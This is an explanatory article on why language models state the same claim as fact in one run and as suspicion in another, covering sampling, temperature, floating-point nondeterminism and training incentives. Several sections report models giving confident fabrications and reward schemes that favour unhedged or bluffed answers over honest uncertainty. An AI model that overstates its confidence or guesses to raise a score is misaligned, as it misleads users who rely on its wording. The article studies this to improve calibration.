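# Why a Language Model States the Same Claim as Fact in One Run and as Suspicion in Another

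## What stays the same and what changes between two runs?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Most models pick each piece partly by chance, so asking the same model a question twice will usually produce two different texts. Often they differ only in a synonym or the order of sentences. Sometimes they disagree about the facts. More oddly, they can also make the same claim with different degrees of certainty.

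Suppose a company gives a model its payment records and asks it to report anything irregular. The report includes the line "Invoice 4417 was paid twice". An hour later, a colleague submits the same records with the same request, and the new report includes "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice". The records, the request and the model's weights are the same in both runs, but the wording could change what a reader does next. A reader of the first report might ask the supplier for a refund, while a reader of the second would probably check the bank statements.

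A run is one complete answer that a model generates from a prompt (the text it receives as input). A second run uses the same model, prompt and settings, so any difference between the two answers must come from something else.

### How a run gets its words

A model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the procedure on the way to a philosophical question, whether a model can have degrees of belief at all. From the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score, the logit, is higher for tokens that are more likely to come next. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

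$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $p_k$ is that token's probability, $N$ is the vocabulary size, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is.

Sampling means picking the next token at random, weighted by these probabilities. After the input "Who directed Fight Club?", the program might pick "David". It appends that token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model to get new probabilities, and picks again, perhaps getting "Fincher". Each pick depends on the earlier ones, so a single early token can change the rest of the answer.

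Keeling and Street illustrate temperature with the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the". Suppose the vocabulary holds only "mat" and "train", with invented logits of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, "mat" gets a probability of 0.88. At 0.5 it gets 0.98, and at 2 it gets 0.73. "Mat" is the more probable token at all three temperatures, but "train" is sampled more often as the temperature rises. Users can also restrict sampling to the *k* most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold *p* (top-p sampling).

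Greedy decoding, which engineers call temperature 0, always picks the most probable token. Two greedy runs of the same prompt often differ, even though in theory they should match word for word. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines gave Alibaba's model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because of rounding. A computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, and the order depended on how many requests the server was handling. When the team switched to software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

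Some of the strongest current models don't offer greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests. For an earlier version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* model card says that Amazon's cloud service accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no setting. At a temperature of 1, the softmax uses the logits unchanged, so each token is sampled from the probabilities that training produced.

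### The claim and the certainty attached to it

A change of words may matter little. The two birthplaces given in the Feynman runs do not conflict, because Queens is part of New York City. A claim is what an answer asserts about the world, apart from how certain it sounds. For short answers to one question, a workable test of whether two claims differ is whether they contradict each other. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses this test. Its example is a model that sometimes gives Barack Obama's birthplace as "Honolulu, Hawaii" and sometimes just as "Hawaii". The shorter answer is less informative, but both can be true.

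A language model can state the same claim with different degrees of certainty, up to the point where it expresses so much doubt that it no longer makes the claim. To build the dataset for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers had a language model write 50 sentences answering how old Ken Noda was when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House. All 50 were supposed to convey the same answer, 20. Ten sentences each were to express high, moderate, low and lowest confidence, and the last ten were to express complete uncertainty and decline to reply. Those last ten are hard to reconcile with the requirement to convey the same answer, because a sentence that declines to answer no longer asserts that Noda was 20.

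Two runs can therefore relate in four ways.

| | Same certainty | Different certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Same claim** | "Invoice 4417 was paid twice." / "The company paid invoice 4417 two times." | "Invoice 4417 was paid twice." / "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice." |
| **Different claim** | "Invoice 4417 was paid twice." / "Invoice 4417 was paid once." | "Invoice 4417 was paid twice." / "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid only once." |

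*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a claim that changes between runs. When asked who voiced Gomez in the Hanna-Barbera cartoons of *The Addams Family*, Google's Gemma 3 27B always gave the correct answer, "John Astin", with greedy decoding, but sometimes answered "Ted Cassidy" with sampling.

Published pairs of answers that differ in certainty are easy to find, but most don't come from two runs of the same prompt. Yona and colleagues list several. One answer to the question of who produced the film *No Clue* states as fact that Carl Bessai did, while another names him after opening with "I'm not certain, but I believe." For the screenwriter of *The Dress*, the unhedged answer names Harold Pinter and the hedged one names Alex van Warmerdam, so both the claim and the certainty changed. These pairs illustrate the difference well,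 but they are poor evidence about chance because the researchers used greedy decoding for both answers and a different prompt for the hedged ones. That prompt asked the model to express its uncertainty and included worked examples.

The subject here is the top right of the table, where the claim holds and the certainty moves.

### What "certain" can mean

A hedge is a word or phrase that makes a claim less certain, such as "I suspect" or "probably". Researchers often call hedges "epistemic markers". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) defines these as wording that expresses ambiguity, caution or indecisiveness about the content of a text.

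Hedges attach to claims, not to whole answers. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that responds to a request about Obama with "Barack Obama is an American politician" and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". That is one answer with two claims, and only the birth year carries any doubt. An audit report with thirty findings could mix firm and tentative ones in the same way, and a second run could change which are which. (Nearly all the research concerns short factual questions, so carrying it over to a report of that length is an extrapolation.)

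Decisiveness is how likely a reader would think a claim is, from 0 to 1, judging by the wording alone. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how certain an assertion "sounds". "Invoice 4417 was paid twice" would score close to 1, and "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice" would score a good deal lower. Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in words or as a figure, as in "I am 90% sure". A model may use words differently from its readers. Liu and Cohan raise the possibility of a model that consistently writes "perhaps" when its own confidence is high. A reader who knew about this strange habit could still learn something about the model's confidence from the word.

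A single answer does not show a model's intrinsic confidence in a claim. To estimate it, researchers ask the model the same question many more times (Yona and colleagues used 20 runs) and calculate the share of new answers that do not contradict the claim. They ignore hedges, so if the claim is that Obama was born in 1961, "I think he was born in 1961" counts as agreement and "Probably 1955" as contradiction. If the company paid invoice 4417 twice in 18 of 20 new answers and once in the other two, intrinsic confidence in the double payment is 0.9, however many of the 18 begin with "I suspect".

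Intrinsic confidence depends on the model, the prompt and the settings together, so it is the same for both invoice reports, even though their sentences differ in decisiveness. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes that hedges should convey intrinsic confidence, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means a conflicting answer is likely. By that standard, at least one of the invoice reports misstates the model's confidence, though perhaps only slightly.

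It is safer to read "intrinsic confidence" as the frequency of an answer across runs than as a degree of belief. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that models have degrees of belief. They also point out that the count of answers depends on settings outside the model. At a lower temperature, the runs agree more often even though the model has not changed. They suggest counting at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off, but even then they see no established reason why the split of answers should reveal a belief.

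### Reasons to hedge

A report on invoice 4417 should perhaps hedge because the model's answers vary. Matching payments to invoices across hundreds of lines can go wrong, and some runs may conclude that the company paid only once. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes the same pattern for missing knowledge. When a question has one correct answer and the model lacks it, probability spreads over several candidates, and sampled answers contradict one another. A fitting hedge admits this limit, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1908", which Yona and colleagues propose for a question about the first airline meal.

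An ambiguous question calls for different wording: the answer has to ask which meaning is intended or name the reading it assumes. "Paid twice" could mean that the company paid the full amount two times or that it settled a single bill in two instalments, and better bookkeeping would not resolve that ambiguity. For a question about the release of the first Harry Potter film, the suggested wording is "If you mean the global premiere date, the answer is 4 November 2001". *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses one way to detect ambiguity, which is to clarify the question and see whether the model's uncertainty falls sharply. The model's answer may give no sign of the ambiguity. In the experiments in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could often identify an ambiguous question when the prompt asked them to, but did not reveal the ambiguity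 otherwise.

Thin evidence can also justify a hedge. Suppose the records show two transfers of the same amount to the same supplier, and only one carries the invoice number. Every run might conclude that the company paid twice, which would put intrinsic confidence at 1. "I suspect" would still be the right phrase, because the records do not establish that both transfers were for the same invoice. A score that compares hedges only with the spread of the model's answers would count this hedge as needless.

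Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, treat missing documents as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside ambiguous queries and the model's limited ability. They had six models choose whether to search for documents, ask the user, or reason further in each case. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly about 55% of the time. The models were strongly biased towards treating the query as ambiguous. For example, given a clear request for the best yoga class in New York and an irrelevant document about London, a model might ask whether the user meant London. So a model's explanation for its hedge may also be wrong.

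The missing invoice number, the double meaning of "paid twice" and the model's unreliable matching are the same in both runs. Whether the answer mentions them varies by chance, because the model samples the tokens in "I suspect" as it does any others. A reason for doubt can make those tokens more likely without making them certain to appear. If the model's answers vary, a run that produces "paid twice" may or may not include a phrase expressing doubt. If the question is ambiguous, the model may explain its reading in one run and adopt a reading without comment in another. If the evidence is thin, it may mention the unlabelled transfer in one run and omit it in the next. Keeling and Street make the same observation about numerical confidence, where the model reports one of several possible figures, each with its own probability. Greedy decoding would remove this randomness by always choosing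 the most probable token, but the output would be the same whether that token led by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1.

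## How does random sampling choose between a hedge and a flat statement?

Suppose the model has read the payment records and is about to write the first token of its finding. In this example, "Invoice" has a probability of 0.6 and "I" has a probability of 0.4; a real model's probabilities come from training. Assume also that "Invoice" always leads to "Invoice 4417 was paid twice", and "I" always leads to "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice". The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, then writes "Invoice" if the number is below 0.6 and "I" otherwise. The payment records affect the 0.6 threshold but not the random number.

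Two runs are independent draws. Both come out flat with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both come out hedged with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. That leaves 0.48, so two colleagues who submit the same records will get reports that differ in certainty almost half the time. With five runs, the chance of seeing both wordings is $1 - 0.6^5 - 0.4^5$, or about 91%. If the hedge had a probability of only 0.1, two runs would still differ 18% of the time, and five runs would include both wordings 41% of the time.

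### What temperature does to the hedge

Dividing the logits by the temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The hedge's probability becomes

$$p_{\text{hedge}}(T) = \frac{0.4^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T} + 0.6^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the hedge's probability is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31. At a temperature of 2 the formula takes square roots, and that probability rises to about 0.45.

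| Setting | Probability of the hedge | Two runs differ | Five runs include both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, in theory | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 43% | 84% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.40 | 48% | 91% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.45 | 49% | 93% |

Changing the temperature between 0.5 and 2 makes little difference to how often two runs disagree. Even at 0.2, the hedge would keep a probability of about 0.12. Top-p sampling, however, can remove the hedge entirely. "Invoice" alone is enough to meet a threshold of 0.5, so the hedge is dropped, while a threshold of 0.95 keeps both tokens.

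A real model has more than two ways to begin, and it can also hedge later, as in "Invoice 4417 was probably paid twice". It samples again at each point where a hedge could appear. If a report with a flat opening had a 10% chance of including "probably" later, the share of hedged reports would rise from 40% to 46%.

### Which tokens are real forks?

Chance plays little part in choosing most tokens in an answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this with entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning about competition maths problems at a temperature of 1. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which for two candidates means a split of roughly 99.9 to 0.1. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The 60/40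 split in the invoice example has an entropy of 0.673, so it would fall just inside that fifth. The high-entropy tokens were typically words such as "however", "unless" and "suppose", while the low-entropy ones were typically word endings and pieces of formulas.

High entropy does not prove that a choice matters. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's". The model may be split between them, but the rest of the text will mean much the same either way. A split between "Invoice" and "The" in the invoice report could also be harmless, because "The company paid invoice 4417 twice" is also a flat statement. To find out whether a token matters, someone has to swap it for another and let the model write the rest.

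Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this systematically with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took 30 items from each of seven tasks, including maths problems, exam questions and short stories, and had the model write one answer to each. At every position in that answer, they substituted each token that had a probability of at least 5% and had the model complete the text 30 times from there. A second model, Google's Gemini Flash, then extracted the final answer from each completion. This let them estimate how likely each final answer was at every position in the text.

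The estimate sometimes jumped, as it did in a question that depended on identifying an American actress born on a particular date. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th, the model generated the name Mia Sara, and from then on nearly every completion ended with that wrong answer. Another jump came at a more trivial-looking point in a maths problem about electricity use, where the leading answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by".

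A statistical test found at least one such jump in 63% of the letter-joining puzzles, 43% of the exam questions and around 30% of the problems in each of two maths sets. The figure was 7% for the stories and zero for a simple coin-flipping task. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely the model was to generate a whole answer without sampling a token that would substantially change the likely outcome. The averages ranged from 13% for the exam questions to 33% for one of the maths sets.

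None of these forks was between a hedge and a flat statement. The second model reduced each completion to its final answer, or to one of two endings for the stories, so "I suspect it was Robin Tunney" and "It was Robin Tunney" would have counted as the same outcome. The experiment makes it plausible that one token can determine how certain a whole answer sounds, but it did not test that. The method could be adapted fairly easily to do so by having the second model score how decisive each completion is. Bigelow and colleagues put the cost of their analysis at about $2 per answer.

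### Why an early token matters

Each token depends on the ones before it, so a different first token can affect whether the rest of the paragraph adds caveats or elaborates on the claim. After "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice", a likely continuation is "although one of the transfers carries no invoice number". After "Invoice 4417 was paid twice", the model may well state the amount and recommend asking the supplier for a refund. These continuations are guesses about the wording of audit reports.

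*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example of the same thing happening with content. In one maths problem, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began its solution with "The" and then left out that the problem covered 24 weeks. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common words, it began with "Each", kept the 24 weeks and got the right answer. "Each" had been among the model's top three candidates before this change. The researchers do not claim to have isolated the effect of that one token.

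People also commit themselves as they talk, but they can take a word back. Bigelow and colleagues imagine a storyteller who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel but accidentally says "hole". The storyteller would correct the slip, whereas a language model might go on to tell a story about a hole. The researchers acknowledge that a model with hidden reasoning may be different. If such a model goes through the payment records before writing the report, and its reasoning mentions that one transfer has no invoice number, "I suspect" could already be by far the most likely wording when the visible answer begins. The random choice that led to the hedge would then have come earlier, at whichever token led the reasoning to mention the missing number.

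### What a greedy test misses

If a tester asks the model 100 questions, each with a 60% chance of a flat opening and a 40% chance of a hedged one, greedy decoding will choose the flat opening every time, and the tester will count no hedges. Users who ask the same questions at a temperature of 1 will see about 40. The tester's count is correct for greedy decoding, but these users get the flat opening only about 60% of the time.

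Greedy results also distort changes in a model. Sun and Zhang (2025) illustrate this in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* with a model choosing between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies. A price cut that raises the probability of Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the greedy choice, but one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.49 does not. In the same way, a trivial update could seem to turn a model that never hedges into one that always does, while an update that made hedging almost 50 times as likely could leave the greedy output unchanged.

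Greedy decoding can produce a flat statement even when most sampled answers are hedged. Suppose the probabilities for the first token are 0.45 for "Invoice", 0.2 for "I" (as in "I suspect"), 0.2 for "It" (as in "It appears") and 0.15 for "Possibly". Greedy decoding picks "Invoice" because it is the most probable single token, although 55% of sampled reports would open with a hedge. A hedge can begin in many more ways than a plain statement can, so this may not be rare.

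In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object in general to judging a model by one greedy answer per prompt. They argue that rare but dangerous outputs appear only when testers sample repeatedly, and that testers should care whether the mix of outputs is stable, not whether every text is identical. They accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging and some audits. Their point seems right for measuring how often a model hedges, since the tester wants to know the mix of hedged and flat answers.

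### Why temperature 0 can still produce two wordings

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but it leaves the rounding errors that led to Thinking Machines' 80 different biographies of Feynman. These errors can change with the order in which a computer adds numbers. In an extreme case, if it adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, the answer is 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1.

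Researchers disagree about why the order changes. A common explanation, given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that graphics processors run many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines quote that paper and reply that it misses the main cause. They say the order changes because servers process requests together in batches of varying size, and the software divides up long sums differently for different batch sizes. According to them, the usual calculations behind an answer do not depend on which parallel calculation finishes first. When they repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results matched to the last bit.

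The experiments by Yuan and colleagues fit that account well enough, because they varied the batch size along with the type and number of processors. In one example, two runs produced identical text up to a point where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each run output its more probable word, and the texts diverged from there. With BF16, a compact 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model on a maths competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 hardware set-ups. With the more precise 32-bit format FP32, the accuracy did not vary.

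Rounding would almost never turn "Invoice" into "I suspect" if their probabilities were 60% and 40%, because the gap between the two logits would be $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 predictions that a very small Qwen model made for texts processed alone and in a batch of 32. In the 16-bit format FP16, the top token changed 62 times, always where the gap was below 0.05. The errors were eight times larger in BF16, but 99.9% of them were still no bigger than 0.375. Rounding could much more easily change a flat opening at 51% to a hedge at 49%, because the gap there is only 0.04.

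The longer an answer runs, the more likely it is that rounding has changed a token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier work in which batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. Even at 0.3%, and treating the tokens as independent, a 200-token answer would have about a 45% chance of at least one change, and everything after that change could differ. In Du and Khan (2026), *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switching between BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware changed the greedy output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark. So the thirtieth finding in an audit report is probably more at risk from rounding than the first, even if the hedge and the flat statement have very different probabilities at that point.

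Users of commercial services see these differences. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models, including GPT-4o, eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each set ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. A model's accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. They also report a gap of about 70 points between two hypothetical scores, one that counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right and one that counts it only if all ten did.

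Atil and colleagues' comparison of texts and answers is closer to the invoice reports. One task asked for the funniest alteration of a band name or film title. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but the ten texts were never identical. On college maths, all ten answers matched for half the questions, and again the ten texts never did. The wording was much less stable than the answer, even without deliberate sampling. They did not check whether the rewordings made an answer sound more or less certain.

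Operators can remove this variation with fixed-order software, but it runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines' test on one processor, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with an improved version of its fixed-order software. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to leave bigger gaps between the top two tokens. That cut token changes by 35% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, but near-ties remained. They also warn that a test can miss the problem by luck. One small Qwen model showed no batching errors with texts of 512 tokens, while more than half of its predictions shifted slightly with texts of 256. None of these repairs stops the wording from varying when a model samples at a temperature of 1, because "I suspect" still has a probability of 0.4 however exactly the computer calculates it.

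### Seeing the probability behind the draw

It takes many runs to estimate the 0.4 probability of a hedge by counting hedges. In 20 runs the expected number is eight, but anything from four to twelve would be unremarkable. A tester would need about 370 runs to estimate the probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. In the simplified example, a tester who can see the token probabilities could read 0.4 directly from a single run.

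Sun and Zhang measured how much this helps in their nappy experiment. They asked GPT-4o to choose Pampers, Huggies or neither at 16 different prices for Pampers, with 1,000 runs per price at a temperature of 1. For each run they recorded the option it named, which they call the model choice, and the probabilities of the options at the token that determined which one it named, which they call the model belief. Despite that name, the method doesn't depend on models having degrees of belief, which is in doubt. Averaged over the runs, the two measures gave almost the same market share for Pampers at every price, but the average variance from run to run was 0.1109 for the choices and 0.0046 for the probabilities, a ratio of about 24.

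Choices vary more than the probabilities behind them because a choice can only be 0 or 1, however moderate its probability. In the invoice example, the hedge's probability is 0.4 in every run, so it has no variance, while the sampled wording has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. GPT-4o's probabilities varied a little because the words before the brand name differed. Some answers began "I would choose" and others "Based on the information provided". The variance of the choices is the variance of the probabilities plus the variance that the final draw adds. For GPT-4o, changes in the probabilities contributed only about 4% of that total, and the draw contributed the other 96%.

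It is unknown whether hedges divide up the same way, but the mechanism is the same, and it also applies when a model states its confidence as a number. If hedges do divide up this way, most of the difference between "Invoice 4417 was paid twice" and "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice" does not come from a change in the model's probabilities between the two runs.

But hedges are harder to measure than brands. Sun and Zhang point out that the deciding token is difficult to locate when a model reasons at length first, and that some services return only the final text. Even a short answer may have no single token that decides whether it hedges, because the doubt can appear as "I suspect" at the start, "probably" halfway through or a caveat one sentence later. There are far too many continuations containing such hedges to list them all and add up their probabilities, so in practice the tester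 has to go back to sampling.

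## Why does training leave both wordings open to the model?

Sampling can pick "I suspect" only if the phrase has some probability, which was 0.4 in the invoice example. A real model gets these probabilities from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict each next token in an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they use examples and rewards to adjust the base model until it behaves like an assistant. Pretraining gives both wordings some probability, and post-training changes the balance between them.

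### The mixture in the training text

People state the same fact with different certainty. Two auditors with the same ledger might write "was paid twice" and "appears to have been paid twice", perhaps because one of them has a more nervous legal department. Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce this mixture. It minimises the average of $-\ln \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a piece of training text $x$. Suppose that in some situation 60% of reports are flat and 40% are hedged, and nothing earlier in the text reveals which kind is coming. If the model gives the flat wording a probability of $q$, the average loss is

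$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when $q$, the probability the model gives to the unhedged wording, is 0.6. Raising $q$ to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.984, because the model then gives the hedged wording a probability of only 0.1. A model that always expected the more common wording would predict the reports less accurately.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument. If a model's probabilities for a large group of texts are too high overall, scaling them down would reduce the loss, so training tends to correct the error. The paper covers true and false statements and doesn't measure how often people hedge a given fact. We can therefore only infer that mixed wording in the training text leads to mixed wording in the model, though the loss function makes that inference hard to avoid.

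A hedge in the training text reflects the writer's doubt, which may have little to do with what the model has learned. An obituary states a date of birth without hedging because the family knew it. A model that has seen the date once may not retain it but still learn that people state birthdays without hedging. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the data contain no errors and include some "I don't know" replies.

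They also asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all without hedging, though the real date is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training as well as pretraining, so the example can't show which stage was responsible.

### What a reward does to the odds

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning may follow: the model writes answers, a scoring system rewards them, and the software makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, approximate the effect of one small update as

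$$\pi'(z \mid x) \propto \pi(z \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(z;x)}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the probabilities of answer $z$ to prompt $x$ before and after the update, $r$ is the reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. For the two invoice reports, the update multiplies the odds of the flat wording over the hedged one by $e^{\eta(r_{\text{flat}} - r_{\text{hedged}})}$.

Suppose the base model hedges 60% of the time. If the exponents from successive updates add up to 0.81, the odds of stating the claim as fact rise by a factor of 2.25, and the model hedges 40% of the time. For it to hedge in fewer than one run in a thousand, the exponents would have to add up to about 7.3. A consistent enough preference could reach that total, but with a weak or inconsistent one the model will keep using both wordings. If the two wordings earn the same reward, the formula leaves their odds as they were after pretraining.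 Real updates are messier, because they change parameters that affect many answers at once.

### Rewards for answers that people prefer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of this process on models available in 2023. They gave the models exam questions and, in most prompts, asked them to indicate their certainty. Three GPT-3 models represented the successive stages: a base model, a fine-tuned one and one trained with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners (phrases such as "I'm certain"), and the third used more strengtheners. Meta's LLaMA-2 base models also had a higher ratio of hedges to strengtheners than their chat versions.

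So the models already gave hedges substantial probability before RLHF, at least when the prompt invited them. The comparison is weaker evidence that RLHF itself caused the reversal, because the LLaMA-2 chat models had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF.

Zhou and colleagues then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, using questions about capital cities and 30 common ways of opening an answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The highest-scoring wording was thus the equivalent of "Invoice 4417 was paid twice", which doesn't declare certainty. Readers still treat such wording as certain. In a separate experiment, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners.

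The human preferences behind the reward model were much less lopsided. In the comparison data, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. If there were equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, about 47% of the texts containing a hedge were chosen. Annotators may also have rejected some of these texts because they were poor answers rather than because they hedged. The reward-model test is better controlled because it changes only the wording and keeps the same question. But a hedge about a capital city is usually unnecessary, so a low score there doesn't show that the model would penalise a justified one.

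It seems reasonably well established that in 2023 one reward model strongly favoured unhedged wording, and that the annotators behind it slightly favoured it too. Neither finding measures the size of this bias in current systems. Later work often treats the bias as settled. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, repeats that annotators often prefer confident answers and argues that models learn to maximise apparent confidence, without running a new test.

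### Rewards for correct answers

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing always scores better on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its rubric might still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a fabrication.

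"I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice" differs from abstaining because it still makes the claim. A grader that checks only the claim will give it the same mark as the unhedged version, so training should leave their relative odds roughly unchanged. A stricter grader might treat the hedge as a failure to answer, which would favour the unhedged version. Neither grader rewards the model for hedging more when it is more likely to be wrong. Applying this analysis to hedges is an inference, because Kalai and colleagues analyse only whether a model answers or abstains.

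In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how such scoring can count against a more cautious system. They put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the cautious version, each model answered twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining.

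Developers also have a legitimate reason to prefer answers to abstentions. Yona and colleagues (2026) found in a simulation that cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% through abstention meant losing 52% of its correct answers. Hedging would keep those answers available, but hedging well doesn't raise an accuracy score.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses $L$ points and abstaining earns nothing, a model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$ if it answers. Answering then gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Their experiment tests what different scoring rules would favour. It doesn't test whether developers' actual choices have made models bluff, which is a plausible inference from incentives.

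### Does post-training make models overconfident?

The evidence is mixed. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers were well calibrated, meaning that options given a probability of 70% were correct about 70% of the time. Afterwards, they were less well calibrated. The charts cover only the probabilities for the letters A to D, so they don't show what happened to phrases such as "I suspect".

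Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), however, found in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that the two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The study compared finished products, which differed in many ways besides post-training.

Post-training can reduce overconfidence when the reward depends on stated confidence. Guo and colleagues trained a model to state a confidence $p$ after its answer. The reward was $2p - p^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest when $p = q$. After training, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.358. The experiment used numerical confidence, so it does not show whether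 such training would also work for ordinary hedges.

### Sounding uncertain and being uncertain

Rewarding decisive wording could make a model's wording diverge from its knowledge only if the two were at least partly separate inside the model. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they are. It measures wording by verbal uncertainty, defined as one minus decisiveness.

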